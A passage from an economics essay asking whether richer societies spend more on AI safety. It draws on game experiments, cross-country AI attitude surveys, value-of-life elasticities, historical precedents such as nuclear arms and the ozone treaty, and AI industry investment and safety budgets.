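A later experiment by Milinski, which included both all-rich groups and groups that mixed rich and poor players, is more encouraging. In MaxPlanckForschung's *Ein Ass im Klima-Poker*, Milinski said he was surprised that rich players gave clearly more in the mixed groups when losses threatened from the middle of the game, even though the chance of an early loss was only 10 percent. Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* attributes this to their having a lot to lose and finding it easier to pay. But wealth alone can't explain why players in the all-rich groups gave less, since they were rich too. Being richer than the others in the group seems to have made the difference, perhaps because these players knew that the poor couldn't cover the cost.

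Wealth may also make people less careful if it protects them. Vicens and colleagues describe an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which groups cooperated less when the rich faced a lower risk of catastrophe than the poor. Human extinction would kill the rich too, but a rich country or company might still believe it could control a dangerous AI better than others.

### Why small sums can't measure the wealth effect

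In both Tavoni's experiment and the Barcelona experiment, the equal and unequal groups had the same total amount of money. These experiments can therefore show the effect of how wealth is divided within a group, but not whether a richer group would spend more on safety than a poorer one.

The sums are also far too small to make anyone richer in the sense the economic argument requires. For someone who spends €20,000 a year, with γ = 2, an extra €40 reduces the value of another euro by only 0.4 percent, so the wealth effect is too weak to detect in either rich or poor players. Players had also owned the money for only a few minutes. Malthouse and colleagues checked whether this mattered by letting some players earn the larger endowment in an arithmetic test while others won it in a lottery. Both groups gave about the same. However, earning money in a five-minute test is still very different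 from saving it over a lifetime or spending ten years building a company.

A bigger budget wouldn't fully solve the problem, because players in these games can lose money but not their lives. When only money is at stake, wealth makes both the cost of safety and the loss from disaster matter less, so richer players lose much of their reason to be more cautious.

Experiments could still test the part of the argument about rivalry. Two players could each receive a starting balance and then race for a prize, with a possible setback that would wipe out both players' money. Researchers could raise the balance and the prize separately to test Gan's prediction that the two have opposite effects on how fast rivals race.

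## Wealth and attitudes to AI in surveys and across countries

Incomes differ far more between countries than between players in any experiment. Output per person in the United States is about 40 times that of Kenya. If safety is a luxury good, Americans should be willing to give up a much larger share of their income than Kenyans to make AI safer. Most surveys instead measure whether people are worried about AI, which is easier to ask about but only a rough guide to what they would pay.

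### Are people in richer countries more worried?

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table compares the answers from nine of these countries with approximate World Bank figures for output per person.

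| Country | Output per person | More concerned than excited | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 50% | 44% |
| Australia | $64,000 | 49% | 65% |
| Germany | $56,000 | 29% | 70% |
| Israel | $54,000 | 21% | 72% |
| South Korea | $36,000 | 16% | 55% |
| Greece | $25,000 | 47% | 22% |
| Brazil | $10,000 | 48% | 36% |
| India | $2,700 | 19% | 89% |
| Kenya | $2,200 | 31% | 54% |

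Across all 25 countries, the correlation between output per person and concern about AI is only about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten. Brazilians, for example, are about as worried as Australians, who are six times as rich, and Germans are slightly less worried than Kenyans. Wealth predicts awareness of AI much better, with a correlation of 0.81 between output per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about it.

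On average, 36.4 percent of people in the 16 high-income countries were mainly concerned, compared with 31.6 percent in the nine middle-income ones. Part of that gap comes from people who gave no answer. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians and Turks chose none of the three options, compared with 2 percent of Americans. Among people who answered, the gap is about two points.

Other surveys find a much clearer difference. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In advanced economies, 39 percent of people trusted AI systems and 65 percent accepted their use, compared with 57 and 84 percent in emerging economies. The Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, describes a similar pattern in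 polling by Ipsos. In every country with output per person below $36,000, after adjusting for local prices, people generally expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, while the most cautious countries were rich.

Gillespie and colleagues' results probably differ from Pew's partly because the surveys reached different people. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80 percent of people in emerging economies, a group that includes India and Nigeria, used AI regularly. Yet fewer than half of the Indians and Kenyans whom Pew interviewed face to face had heard even a little about AI. Gillespie's respondents in poorer countries seem to have had much better internet access than other people there, and Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. A survey that misses people without internet access will therefore overstate enthusiasm for AI in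 a poor country.

Emerging economies aren't always poor. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same study, names six emerging economies where people are especially favourable to AI, including the United Arab Emirates, which is richer per person than Italy or Japan. People in Singapore, another rich country, are strongly optimistic. Norway and Switzerland are among the most cautious countries in the Ipsos polling, but Gillespie and colleagues list both among the advanced economies where people trust AI most. The differences between rich countries are large enough that wealth can't be the main influence on how people feel about AI.

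### Age, trust and fear of losing a job

Rich countries have older populations, and in most of the countries Pew surveyed, older people worry more about AI. Where there is a clear difference, adults over 50 are typically about 17 percentage points more likely to be mainly concerned than adults under 35. If a rich country had 25 more people over 50, and 25 fewer under 35, in every 100 adults than a poor country, the age gap would raise the share who are mainly concerned by about four points, which is most of the difference in Pew's averages. But age can't explain everything, because the gap that Gillespie and colleagues found remained after they controlled for age and education.

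Trust in government to regulate AI predicts concern about AI better than wealth does. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the correlation between concern and trust in one's own country to regulate AI is about −0.5. Greeks have the least trust and are among the most worried, while Indians have the most trust and are among the least worried. Within Greece, 51 percent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16 percent of those who were mainly concerned. It isn't clear which causes which. People who believe their government can control AI may worry less about it, or people who like AI may expect their government to handle it well.

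People in rich countries may also have different reasons to worry. The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which people in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. It gives three possible explanations:

- Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for a lack of skills, while workers in richer countries fear that it will replace them.
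- Workers in richer countries know more about information technology, including its dangers.
- Current AI automates office and service work, which is more common in richer countries.

None of these explanations depends on people valuing their lives more as they get richer. The explanation based on fear of being replaced by AI is nearly the opposite of the standard economic argument, in which rich people worry less about money and more about staying alive. An accountant who wants AI to slow down to keep her salary may not want to pay for protection against an engineered virus.

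Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. This fits Jones's model better, since poorer people in that model accept more danger, and it may be the best evidence for a wealth effect in these surveys. But Pew's question about daily life covers privacy, jobs and friendships as well as catastrophe, so we can't tell from the answers whether people in poorer countries would accept a higher risk of extinction.

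Attitudes can also change much faster than incomes. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that the share of American voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years, to 63 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos polls, people became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to agree that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Average incomes did not change enough over these periods to explain either shift, so people were probably responding to the technology and to news about it.

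### Richer and poorer people in the same country

National averages can't show how income affects individuals' attitudes to AI. Suppose that 80 percent of people in a poor country have low incomes, and that 35 percent of them worry about AI, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. Overall, 33 percent of the population worries. In a rich country, only 20 percent of people have low incomes, and 50 percent of them worry, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The overall share is 42 percent. Worry is more common in the rich country, even though people with higher incomes worry less in both countries. Concluding from the national averages that money makes people more worried is an example of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

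Gillespie and colleagues found less trust in AI in advanced economies, but they also found that people with higher incomes were more likely to trust, accept and use AI, and reported more benefits from it. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew did not compare income groups, but education is a reasonable though imperfect substitute for income.

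This counts somewhat against the idea that safety is a luxury, but doesn't refute it. A manager on a high salary may trust AI because it writes her reports, and still be willing to pay more than her cleaner would to reduce the risk of extinction. The survey answers reflect what people expect to gain, how much danger they see, and how much they value safety, and income can affect all three.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought development was too fast, but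 the national totals can't show whether views also differ by income.

The limited evidence on income suggests smaller differences, which depend on the question:

- CBS News (2025) found that the expectation that AI would harm the American economy was common at all income levels.
- In the December 2025 poll, which Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes, 49 percent of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 37 percent of those earning less.

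The Fox result shows that higher earners are more pessimistic about inequality, which doesn't necessarily make them more cautious about safety. Someone can expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor and also expect to benefit personally.

Using AI might make people more comfortable with it, and richer people use it more. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 34 percent of heavy users had a negative view of AI, compared with 46 percent of non-users. But people who like AI may choose to use it more. In the same survey, 53 percent of adults under 30 had a negative view, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and over, even though Fox found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as the oldest group to use AI every month. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were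 getting worse.

Age makes comparisons between American income groups harder to interpret. Young adults usually earn less than older ones, so if they also worried more about AI, poorer Americans could appear more worried merely because more of them are young. Pew's 2025 survey found the reverse age pattern, which would make poorer Americans appear less worried. Americans over 50 were 7 points more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. Researchers would have to compare people of the same age, education and party to isolate the effect of income, and even then richer people might worry less because their jobs are safer.

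### What people would give up for safety

Some polls ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of other countries. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents also thought, by 55 to 13 percent, that slowing AI development would be a good thing. In the Fox poll nine months earlier, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

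Survey answers depend heavily on how the alternatives are worded. Ipsos (2026), a Google-funded survey of 21 countries, found that people preferred advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. In the Associated Press poll, where Americans rated each goal separately, most said growing the economy was also highly important, and about 8 in 10 wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring. Many people evidently want both safety and growth and would rather not choose between them.

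None of these questions includes a price. Someone who would give up $10 a year for safer AI and someone who would give up $10,000 can both say that safety matters more than winning. The models depend on how much people would give up and on how that amount changes with income.

A survey could measure both by offering people randomly chosen prices for randomly chosen reductions in risk. If people with twice the income would pay a little over twice as much, γ in Jones's formula is close to 1 and wealth has only a weak effect on caution. If they would pay more than four times as much, γ is 2 or higher. The payment should be a tax that everyone has to pay, because people might otherwise refuse in the hope that others would cover the cost. The survey should also state the size of the danger, because people who disagree about the risk will pay different amounts even if they value their lives equally.

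Beliefs about the danger may matter more than income. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic quoted in The Straits Times, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is at least 1 percent a year, about four times the hazard at which the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model would pay for safety immediately at today's incomes. A person on a modest income who accepts Hubinger's estimate has reason to demand more caution than a millionaire who thinks the danger is imaginary.

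The polls also give some evidence about rivalry. In Currie's race model, a follower keeps racing if it thinks defeat would make life even 2 percent worse. Fewer than half of Americans in the Associated Press poll considered it highly important to compete with China on AI, so most don't seem to be that afraid of falling behind. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If he continues to set policy, richer and more cautious voters may have little effect on the race. Safety was also easy to choose because respondents weren't told how far ahead China would get. The majority for it might shrink if people believed they were choosing military defeat.

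### Do richer countries regulate AI more strictly?

If wealth made voters more cautious and governments did what voters wanted, the richest countries would have the strictest AI rules. The European Union fits this prediction fairly well, and the Economics Observatory considers its AI Act the clearest case of public caution leading to regulation. The United States fits it less well. It is about twice as rich per person as the EU, and its people are as worried about AI as Italians and more worried than Germans, but the Straits Times reported in September that calls for federal action had so far produced little.

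The size of the AI industry could explain that contrast, since strict rules would cost the United States more than Europe, but other countries don't fit this pattern. China has the second-largest AI industry and an income per person of about $13,000, and it has had binding rules on public chatbots since 2023. South Korea also has an AI industry, and its public is the least concerned of any that Pew surveyed, yet a general AI law took effect there in January 2026. Vietnam, with an income per person of about $5,000, passed a general AI law in December 2025.

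Neither wealth nor the presence of an AI industry explains which countries have binding rules. The number of laws is also a poor measure of caution about catastrophe, because governments regulate AI for many reasons. China's chatbot rules, for example, are partly about political censorship. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more likely to consider their existing safeguards adequate. They may want less protection, but they may just as easily trust their governments more or have seen less go wrong.

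National wealth is more closely related to whether a government has set up a public institute to test AI systems. Ten members founded an international network of such institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya had high incomes. Australia and Singapore had none of the leading AI developers, so a large AI industry was not necessary for joining. China has a large AI industry and was not a founder, though that may have had more to do with diplomacy than with wealth.

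A rich state can more easily pay for specialist staff and computing power, so it may create an institute even if its citizens are no more cautious than people elsewhere. Testing also costs far less than slowing development, because a government that funds an institute with no power to stop a release gives up almost none of the growth it expects from AI. The models predict that rich societies will give up a great deal of growth.

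## How other dangers changed as societies grew richer

Rich societies have given up a good deal of money and convenience to reduce some older dangers, such as factory accidents and dirty air. They have done much less about others, including nuclear war. These dangers have existed for decades, so we can check whether people spent more on safety as they grew richer, and whether the dangers fell.

### Extra pay for dangerous work

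Many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. When two jobs need similar skills, employers usually have to pay more to fill the more dangerous one. Economists compare the wages of many workers, allow for differences such as education and location, and calculate how much extra pay goes with a higher risk of death.

In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) used five censuses to estimate the value of a statistical life for American men. In one of their estimates for 1980, each extra death per million hours of work went with about $5.66 an hour in extra pay, in 1990 dollars. Over a million hours, that comes to about $5.66 million in extra wages for each extra death, which is the value of a statistical life. Allowing for non-fatal injuries lowered the estimate to about $4.2 million.

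In Costa and Kahn's main estimates, the value of a statistical life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980. Work became much safer over the same period. The death rate in mining fell from six times the rate in manufacturing to twice the rate. Costa and Kahn take this rise in value as strong evidence that demand for safety had grown, because otherwise workers should have valued each further improvement less as their jobs became safer.

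At least 82 percent of the fall in workplace deaths came from safer conditions within industries, not from workers moving to safer industries. Most of the fall came before 1960, and the main federal law on workplace safety was not passed until 1970. Unions, better machinery and state compensation laws probably helped, so wealth was not the only cause. But the standard argument should apply well to workplace safety, because a worker who wants more safety can look for a safer job, and an employer who provides it can pay lower wages.

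### What an elasticity of 1 means

The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, richer people pay more dollars for safety but the same share of their income. Safety is a luxury only if the elasticity is above 1.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the value of a statistical life in the United States at $9.6 million, when income per person was $55,980. At that value, a person with that income would pay $960, or 1.7 percent of a year's income, to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The table shows what the same person would pay if their income doubled.

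| Elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Payment to remove the risk | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $13.6 million | $1,360 | 1.2% |
| 1 | $19.2 million | $1,920 | 1.7% |
| 1.6 | $29.1 million | $2,910 | 2.6% |
| 2 | $38.4 million | $3,840 | 3.4% |

Costa and Kahn found an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, which would make safety a luxury good. However, they compared only five dates, and one of their two estimates is compatible with anything from 0.9 to 2.1.

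Larger collections of studies give lower figures. Viscusi and Masterman analysed 953 estimates and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys instead of wages and found about 0.55 in richer countries and 1 in poorer ones. OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* reviewed 276 studies and found 1.0 to 1.1 across countries. Its estimate for changes within a country over time was higher, but so imprecise that the true figure could be below zero or above 4. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* therefore advises governments to use 1, so that 2 percent growth raises the value of life by 2 percent.

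The rise in the value of life in the United States may also have slowed. Trammell and Jones (*When GDP Misleads*, 2026) calculate that it grew by 2.2 percent a year after inflation between 1940 and 2024, but by only 0.4 percent a year after 1980, when incomes grew several times faster. The slowdown may not be real, because Trammell and Jones join Costa and Kahn's estimates to a government figure that comes from different studies.

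These elasticities give a rough estimate of γ, which the models of AI risk depend on. In Jones's formula, a year of life is worth utility divided by marginal utility. At today's American consumption, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises utility by about a sixth of a percent and lowers marginal utility by γ percent, so the elasticity is about γ + 1/6. Costa and Kahn's results imply a γ of 1.3 to 1.5, but an elasticity of 1 implies about 0.8, and Viscusi and Masterman's American figures imply about 0.4. With γ that low, even a rich society would take large risks for enough growth.

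Studies of how people save, invest and choose their working hours suggest a higher γ, of about 2. But that can't hold everywhere, because an elasticity of 2 would put the value of a life in the poorest countries at about $1,000, less than two years' income. With an elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman get $107,000.

Trammell and Jones think new and better goods may have raised the limit on how much people can gain from consumption. They estimate that Americans' lifetime well-being has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculation gives a doubling, but their estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate they use. If they are right, an AI that invented new kinds of goods could offer a lot even to people who already had plenty of the old ones.

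### Health spending

People also buy safety when they pay for medical care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones point out that a third car adds little to a rich person's life, whereas an extra year of life is as good as the one before it. So as a society gets richer, it should spend a growing share of its income on health. The American share rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000.

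Hall and Jones calculated how much the country should spend on medical care to get the best combination of long life and consumption. With γ = 2, the best share passes 30 percent by 2050. With γ close to 1, it falls over time, because each extra dollar of medical care saves fewer lives while people still get a lot from other consumption.

Actual health spending has risen more slowly than the γ = 2 path. It was 18.0 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes. The share has been similar for a decade, apart from a jump to 19.7 percent in 2020, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *AMA Report* (2026). Americans became roughly a fifth richer over that decade. CMS expects the share to reach 20.3 percent in 2033. Hall and Jones measured the share slightly differently, but to reach 30 percent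 by 2050 it would still have to grow much faster than CMS expects.

The longer record fits their argument better. A forum essay, *The Rising Premium of Life, Part 2*, estimates that health spending per person in wealthy countries has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950 after inflation, while incomes have grown about fourfold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9. Part of the growth in spending comes from higher prices, though. A doctor still needs about half an hour to see a patient, while factories make most goods with far less labour than in 1950, so medical care has become more expensive relative to other things.

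Within the United States, richer people don't spend a larger share of their income on health. Hall and Jones think insurance may hide the effect of income, since insured people of different incomes often get similar treatment. They suggest exercise as a better test, because it takes time and insurance doesn't cover it. Among people with desk jobs, the better paid seem to exercise more, even though an hour of their time is worth more.

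Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists other signs that rich countries are turning towards safety. Health takes a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He calls this evidence correlational. Many other things changed over those decades, including what scientists knew about the dangers.

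### Clean air and carbon dioxide

*Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1994) compared measures of air and water pollution with income per person. Most kinds of pollution rose as poor countries began to grow, then started to fall, usually before income reached $8,000 a person. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality.

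Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002) give several reasons why pollution might follow such a path. People in a poor country care more about jobs than clean air, and their communities can't afford to clean up. As the country gets richer, people value the environment more, its main industries become cleaner, and its regulators become more effective. Only the first of these changes is a wealth effect, and we can't tell from the curve how much of the improvement comes from that change.

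American records suggest that cleaner technology accounts for much of the fall in air pollution. *The Green Solow Model*, a paper on growth and pollution, shows that total emissions of sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide rose and then fell as the country grew richer. But emissions per dollar of output began falling about 25 years before the totals did. For nitrogen oxides the gap was about 50 years, and the total had barely stopped rising when the paper's data ended. A sudden public demand for clean air can't explain improvements that began decades before total emissions stopped rising.

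The statistics behind the curve are also weak. Stern (2015) recounts in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* that economists criticised them almost from the start. The curve for several important air pollutants changed greatly when researchers added more cities and years or made small changes to the equations. Later estimates put the turning points at much higher incomes. Grossman and Krueger's more modest finding, that growth does not steadily make the environment worse, has held up better than the curve.

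Carbon dioxide fits the curve worst, and some estimates put the income at which emissions would start to fall above any in the data. Several rich countries have cut their emissions, and Britain's have roughly halved since 1990. But the average American still emits more than six times as much as the average Indian, and the world total has kept rising.

A city that cleans up its smoke gets most of the benefit itself, but the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide is spread around the world. Suppose a country can prevent $200 of harm by spending $50. If the harm is smoke over its own cities, it gains $150. If the harm is global and the country suffers 4 percent of it, it gets only $8 of benefit for its $50. Its people would have to value that benefit more than six times as highly before they would pay on their own. Carbon dioxide has also been harder to cut than sulphur. A power station can filter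 out sulphur and keep burning the same coal, but cutting carbon usually means replacing the fuel.

### The pandemics of 1918 and 2020

Aschenbrenner argues in Works in Progress that wealth explains why people responded more strongly to COVID-19 than to the 1918 influenza. Part of his evidence is that American restrictions in 1918 lasted only about a month on average, although the influenza killed younger people than COVID-19 did.

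But staying at home was much easier in 2020 than in 1918, because millions of people could work by video call and order food online. Wealth and technology had made precautions easier to take, so people might have taken more of them even if they valued their lives no more than their great-grandparents did.

Americans were about twice as rich in 1957 as in 1918, but they closed very little during that year's influenza pandemic. It was much milder than the 1918 pandemic, which may be the whole reason, but caution still did not rise steadily with income.

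Countries with similar incomes also behaved very differently in 2020. A commenter on *Book Review*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's model, notes that Australia and New Zealand had eliminated the virus at home by June without vaccines. So had China, where income per person was about a sixth of the American level. The United States was richer than all three but did not eliminate the virus, and its reported death rate over the whole pandemic was several times Japan's.

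*The Rising Premium of Life, Part 2* gives another reason to doubt that wealth fully explains why people have become more careful, which is that they are more careful even where caution costs no money. Parents now let their children roam less than parents did in 1970, and poor children today have less freedom than rich children had then. The essay's guess is that income explains most of the rise in spending on safety, but only 10 to 40 percent of the changes in behaviour that don't involve money.

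Rich countries spent very little on preventing a pandemic, then spent trillions of dollars once COVID-19 arrived. Staying at home protected the people who did it, whereas a system that detects new viruses is a global public good, which benefits countries whether or not they help fund it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest of these cases to an AI race, because each country feared that if it held back, its rival would not. The table gives approximate figures for the two largest arsenals, excluding retired warheads.

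| Year | US output per person, compared with 1950 | US military spending as a share of output | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 | 5% | 300 | 5 |
| 1967 | 1.5 times | 9% | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 2.2 times | 6% | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | over 4 times | 3% | 3,700 | 4,300 |

Economic growth made the arms race easier for the United States to afford. Between 1950 and 1967, Americans became 50% richer and the number of US warheads grew about a hundredfold. Military spending later fell as a share of the economy, but because the economy had grown, spending per person after inflation was about the same in 1986 and 2025 as in 1967.

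The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States and spent a larger share of its output on its military, probably more than a tenth. It kept adding warheads for two decades after the American total peaked. This fits Currie's model, in which a poorer follower races harder, though Soviet citizens had almost no say in this. Pakistan is a clearer example of a poor country determined to keep up. In 1965, its foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would get one of their own even if they had to eat grass.

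Supporters of nuclear deterrence would object that governments were buying safety when they built warheads. Each government believed a larger arsenal made an attack less likely, and no nuclear war happened. They may be right, but in that case a richer society's wish for safety can speed up an arms race, because the weapons that protect one side threaten the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union made their large cuts in nuclear weapons when their rivalry eased. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and to spend less on the military. The two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. Inspectors checked both sides. Russia kept cutting during the 1990s, while its output per person fell by roughly 40 percent. One of the two rivals was therefore getting poorer during the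 most successful period of disarmament.

Wealth may also have helped less directly, by making comfortable people with a lot to lose readier to protest. Huge crowds in the United States and Western Europe protested against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. But Americans had been nearly as rich in the late 1970s, when the protests were much smaller. The protests grew because relations with the Soviet Union had worsened and war seemed more likely.

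Governments were more willing to adopt safety measures that did not weaken them against their rivals. The United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. It also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. By then its missiles could do the same job, so it lost very little military strength by ending the flights.

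Since then, the arms race has returned despite growing wealth. China had about 240 warheads in 2012 and about 600 in 2025, while its income per person roughly doubled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states, which include some of the world's richest and poorest countries, are modernising their arsenals.

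### The ozone layer and other exceptions

Wealth seems to have helped most where the people who paid for safety also benefited from it, as with safer jobs, medical care and cleaner city air. It helped less with carbon dioxide, where most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries, and least with nuclear weapons, where a country that disarmed alone might have put itself in danger. But several cases don't fit this pattern.

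Some private dangers grew in the United States despite its wealth, even though avoiding them required no coordination with a rival. Deaths from drug overdoses rose by about 500 percent between 1999 and 2021, according to *The Rising Premium of Life, Part 2*, and life expectancy fell for several years. Addiction can overpower a person's wish to stay alive, and the people most at risk were often not the ones who had become richer.

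Rivals have also cooperated against a shared danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. The campaign cost only about $300 million, and neither side lost any military advantage by helping.

Protecting the ozone layer is harder to explain, because countries had to restrict a profitable industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Every country eventually joined, CFC production almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

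Wealth did play a part in this. The US government calculated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers at home would far exceed the cost, even if no other country acted. That calculation depended on assigning a high monetary value to each life. Rich countries also set up a fund to pay poorer ones for switching to other chemicals.

But other conditions made the agreement unusually easy. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little advantage. Consumers could keep their refrigerators, and no government had to worry that a rival with more CFCs would gain a military advantage. By contrast, a country that slowed development of its most advanced AI would have no comparable substitute, and it would have to trust its rivals to slow down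 as well.

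## Money, deployment and restraint in the AI industry

Limits on advanced AI would also threaten far more money than the limits on CFCs did.

### Incomes, investment and safety budgets

Between 2013 and 2025, output per person rose by about a quarter in the United States after inflation and roughly doubled in China. Investment in AI grew much faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $16 billion on buildings and equipment in 2013 and about $410 billion in 2025. In October 2026, Fortune reported their spending plans for the year: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to about $740 billion. Some of the money pays for warehouses and offices, but most of the recent growth has come from spending on data centres and chips.

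General economic growth explains very little of this. If the four companies' spending had only kept pace with American incomes and prices since 2013, it would have been less than $30 billion in 2025. The rest came from the companies' own profits, investors, and a belief that AI would earn far more than it cost.

Nobody publishes a total for spending on AI safety. People in the field roughly estimate that donations were about $2 million in 2014 and about $100 million in 2024. The table compares these figures with the growth in incomes and capital spending.

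| | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per person, after inflation | 2013 | 2025 | about 1.2 times |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $16 billion (2013) | $410 billion (2025) | about 25 times |
| The same, with plans for 2026 | $16 billion (2013) | $740 billion (2026) | about 45 times |
| Donations for AI safety | $2 million (2014) | $100 million (2024) | about 50 times |

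Donations for safety grew proportionally at least as fast as capital spending, as one would expect if safety were a luxury good. But they started from almost nothing and rose by about $100 million, while capital spending rose by almost $400 billion.

The largest safety budgets are probably inside the AI companies, which don't report them separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and reducing the risks, but he gives no amount. If the four big spenders put 1 percent of their 2026 capital budgets into safety, they would spend $7.4 billion, far more than all the donations combined. Any estimate of total safety spending is therefore mostly a guess about these internal budgets.

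Promises about internal budgets are hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and former staff said the team never received that much.

Few spending figures are public, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for outside evaluation. That is $200 million a year, about twice what donors gave to the whole field in 2024. The contract also gives reason to doubt Accenture's independence, since its fee comes from the company it is supposed to check.

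This safety spending is small compared with the optimal amounts in Jones's model. In about two-thirds of his simulations, the best level was at least 1 percent of GDP, which is now about $300 billion a year for the United States. Even if the companies' internal safety work cost $10 billion a year, total safety spending would be about a thirtieth of that.

### Safety money from AI fortunes

People who got rich from technology have paid for much of the independent work on AI safety. About half of the donations in 2024 came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, is another large donor.

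Future donations could be much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they together own a tenth of the company, the pledge is worth about $96 billion at the $1.2 trillion valuation Parekh gives. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that held about a quarter of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

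Donations are the clearest way AI wealth could make AI safer. But Anthropic's co-founders can give to any cause they like, and the foundation hasn't said how much of its $25 billion will go to safety. The money also depends on AI shares staying valuable. If a slowdown halved Anthropic's value, it would also halve the value of the co-founders' pledge, so even a donor who cares only about safety has some reason to want the company to do well.

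Donations may also arrive too late. Selling shares, hiring staff and choosing projects can take years, whereas a developer can spend new money on chips as soon as a supplier has them. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early protects every later system. A billion dollars for safety research in 2026 could therefore be worth more than several billion in 2030, although nobody has measured the difference.

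### Cheap capital and the price of speed

Investors' enthusiasm lets AI companies fund computing power by selling a smaller share of themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising $30 billion at that valuation would require selling about 2 percent of the company, compared with about 19 percent at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion.

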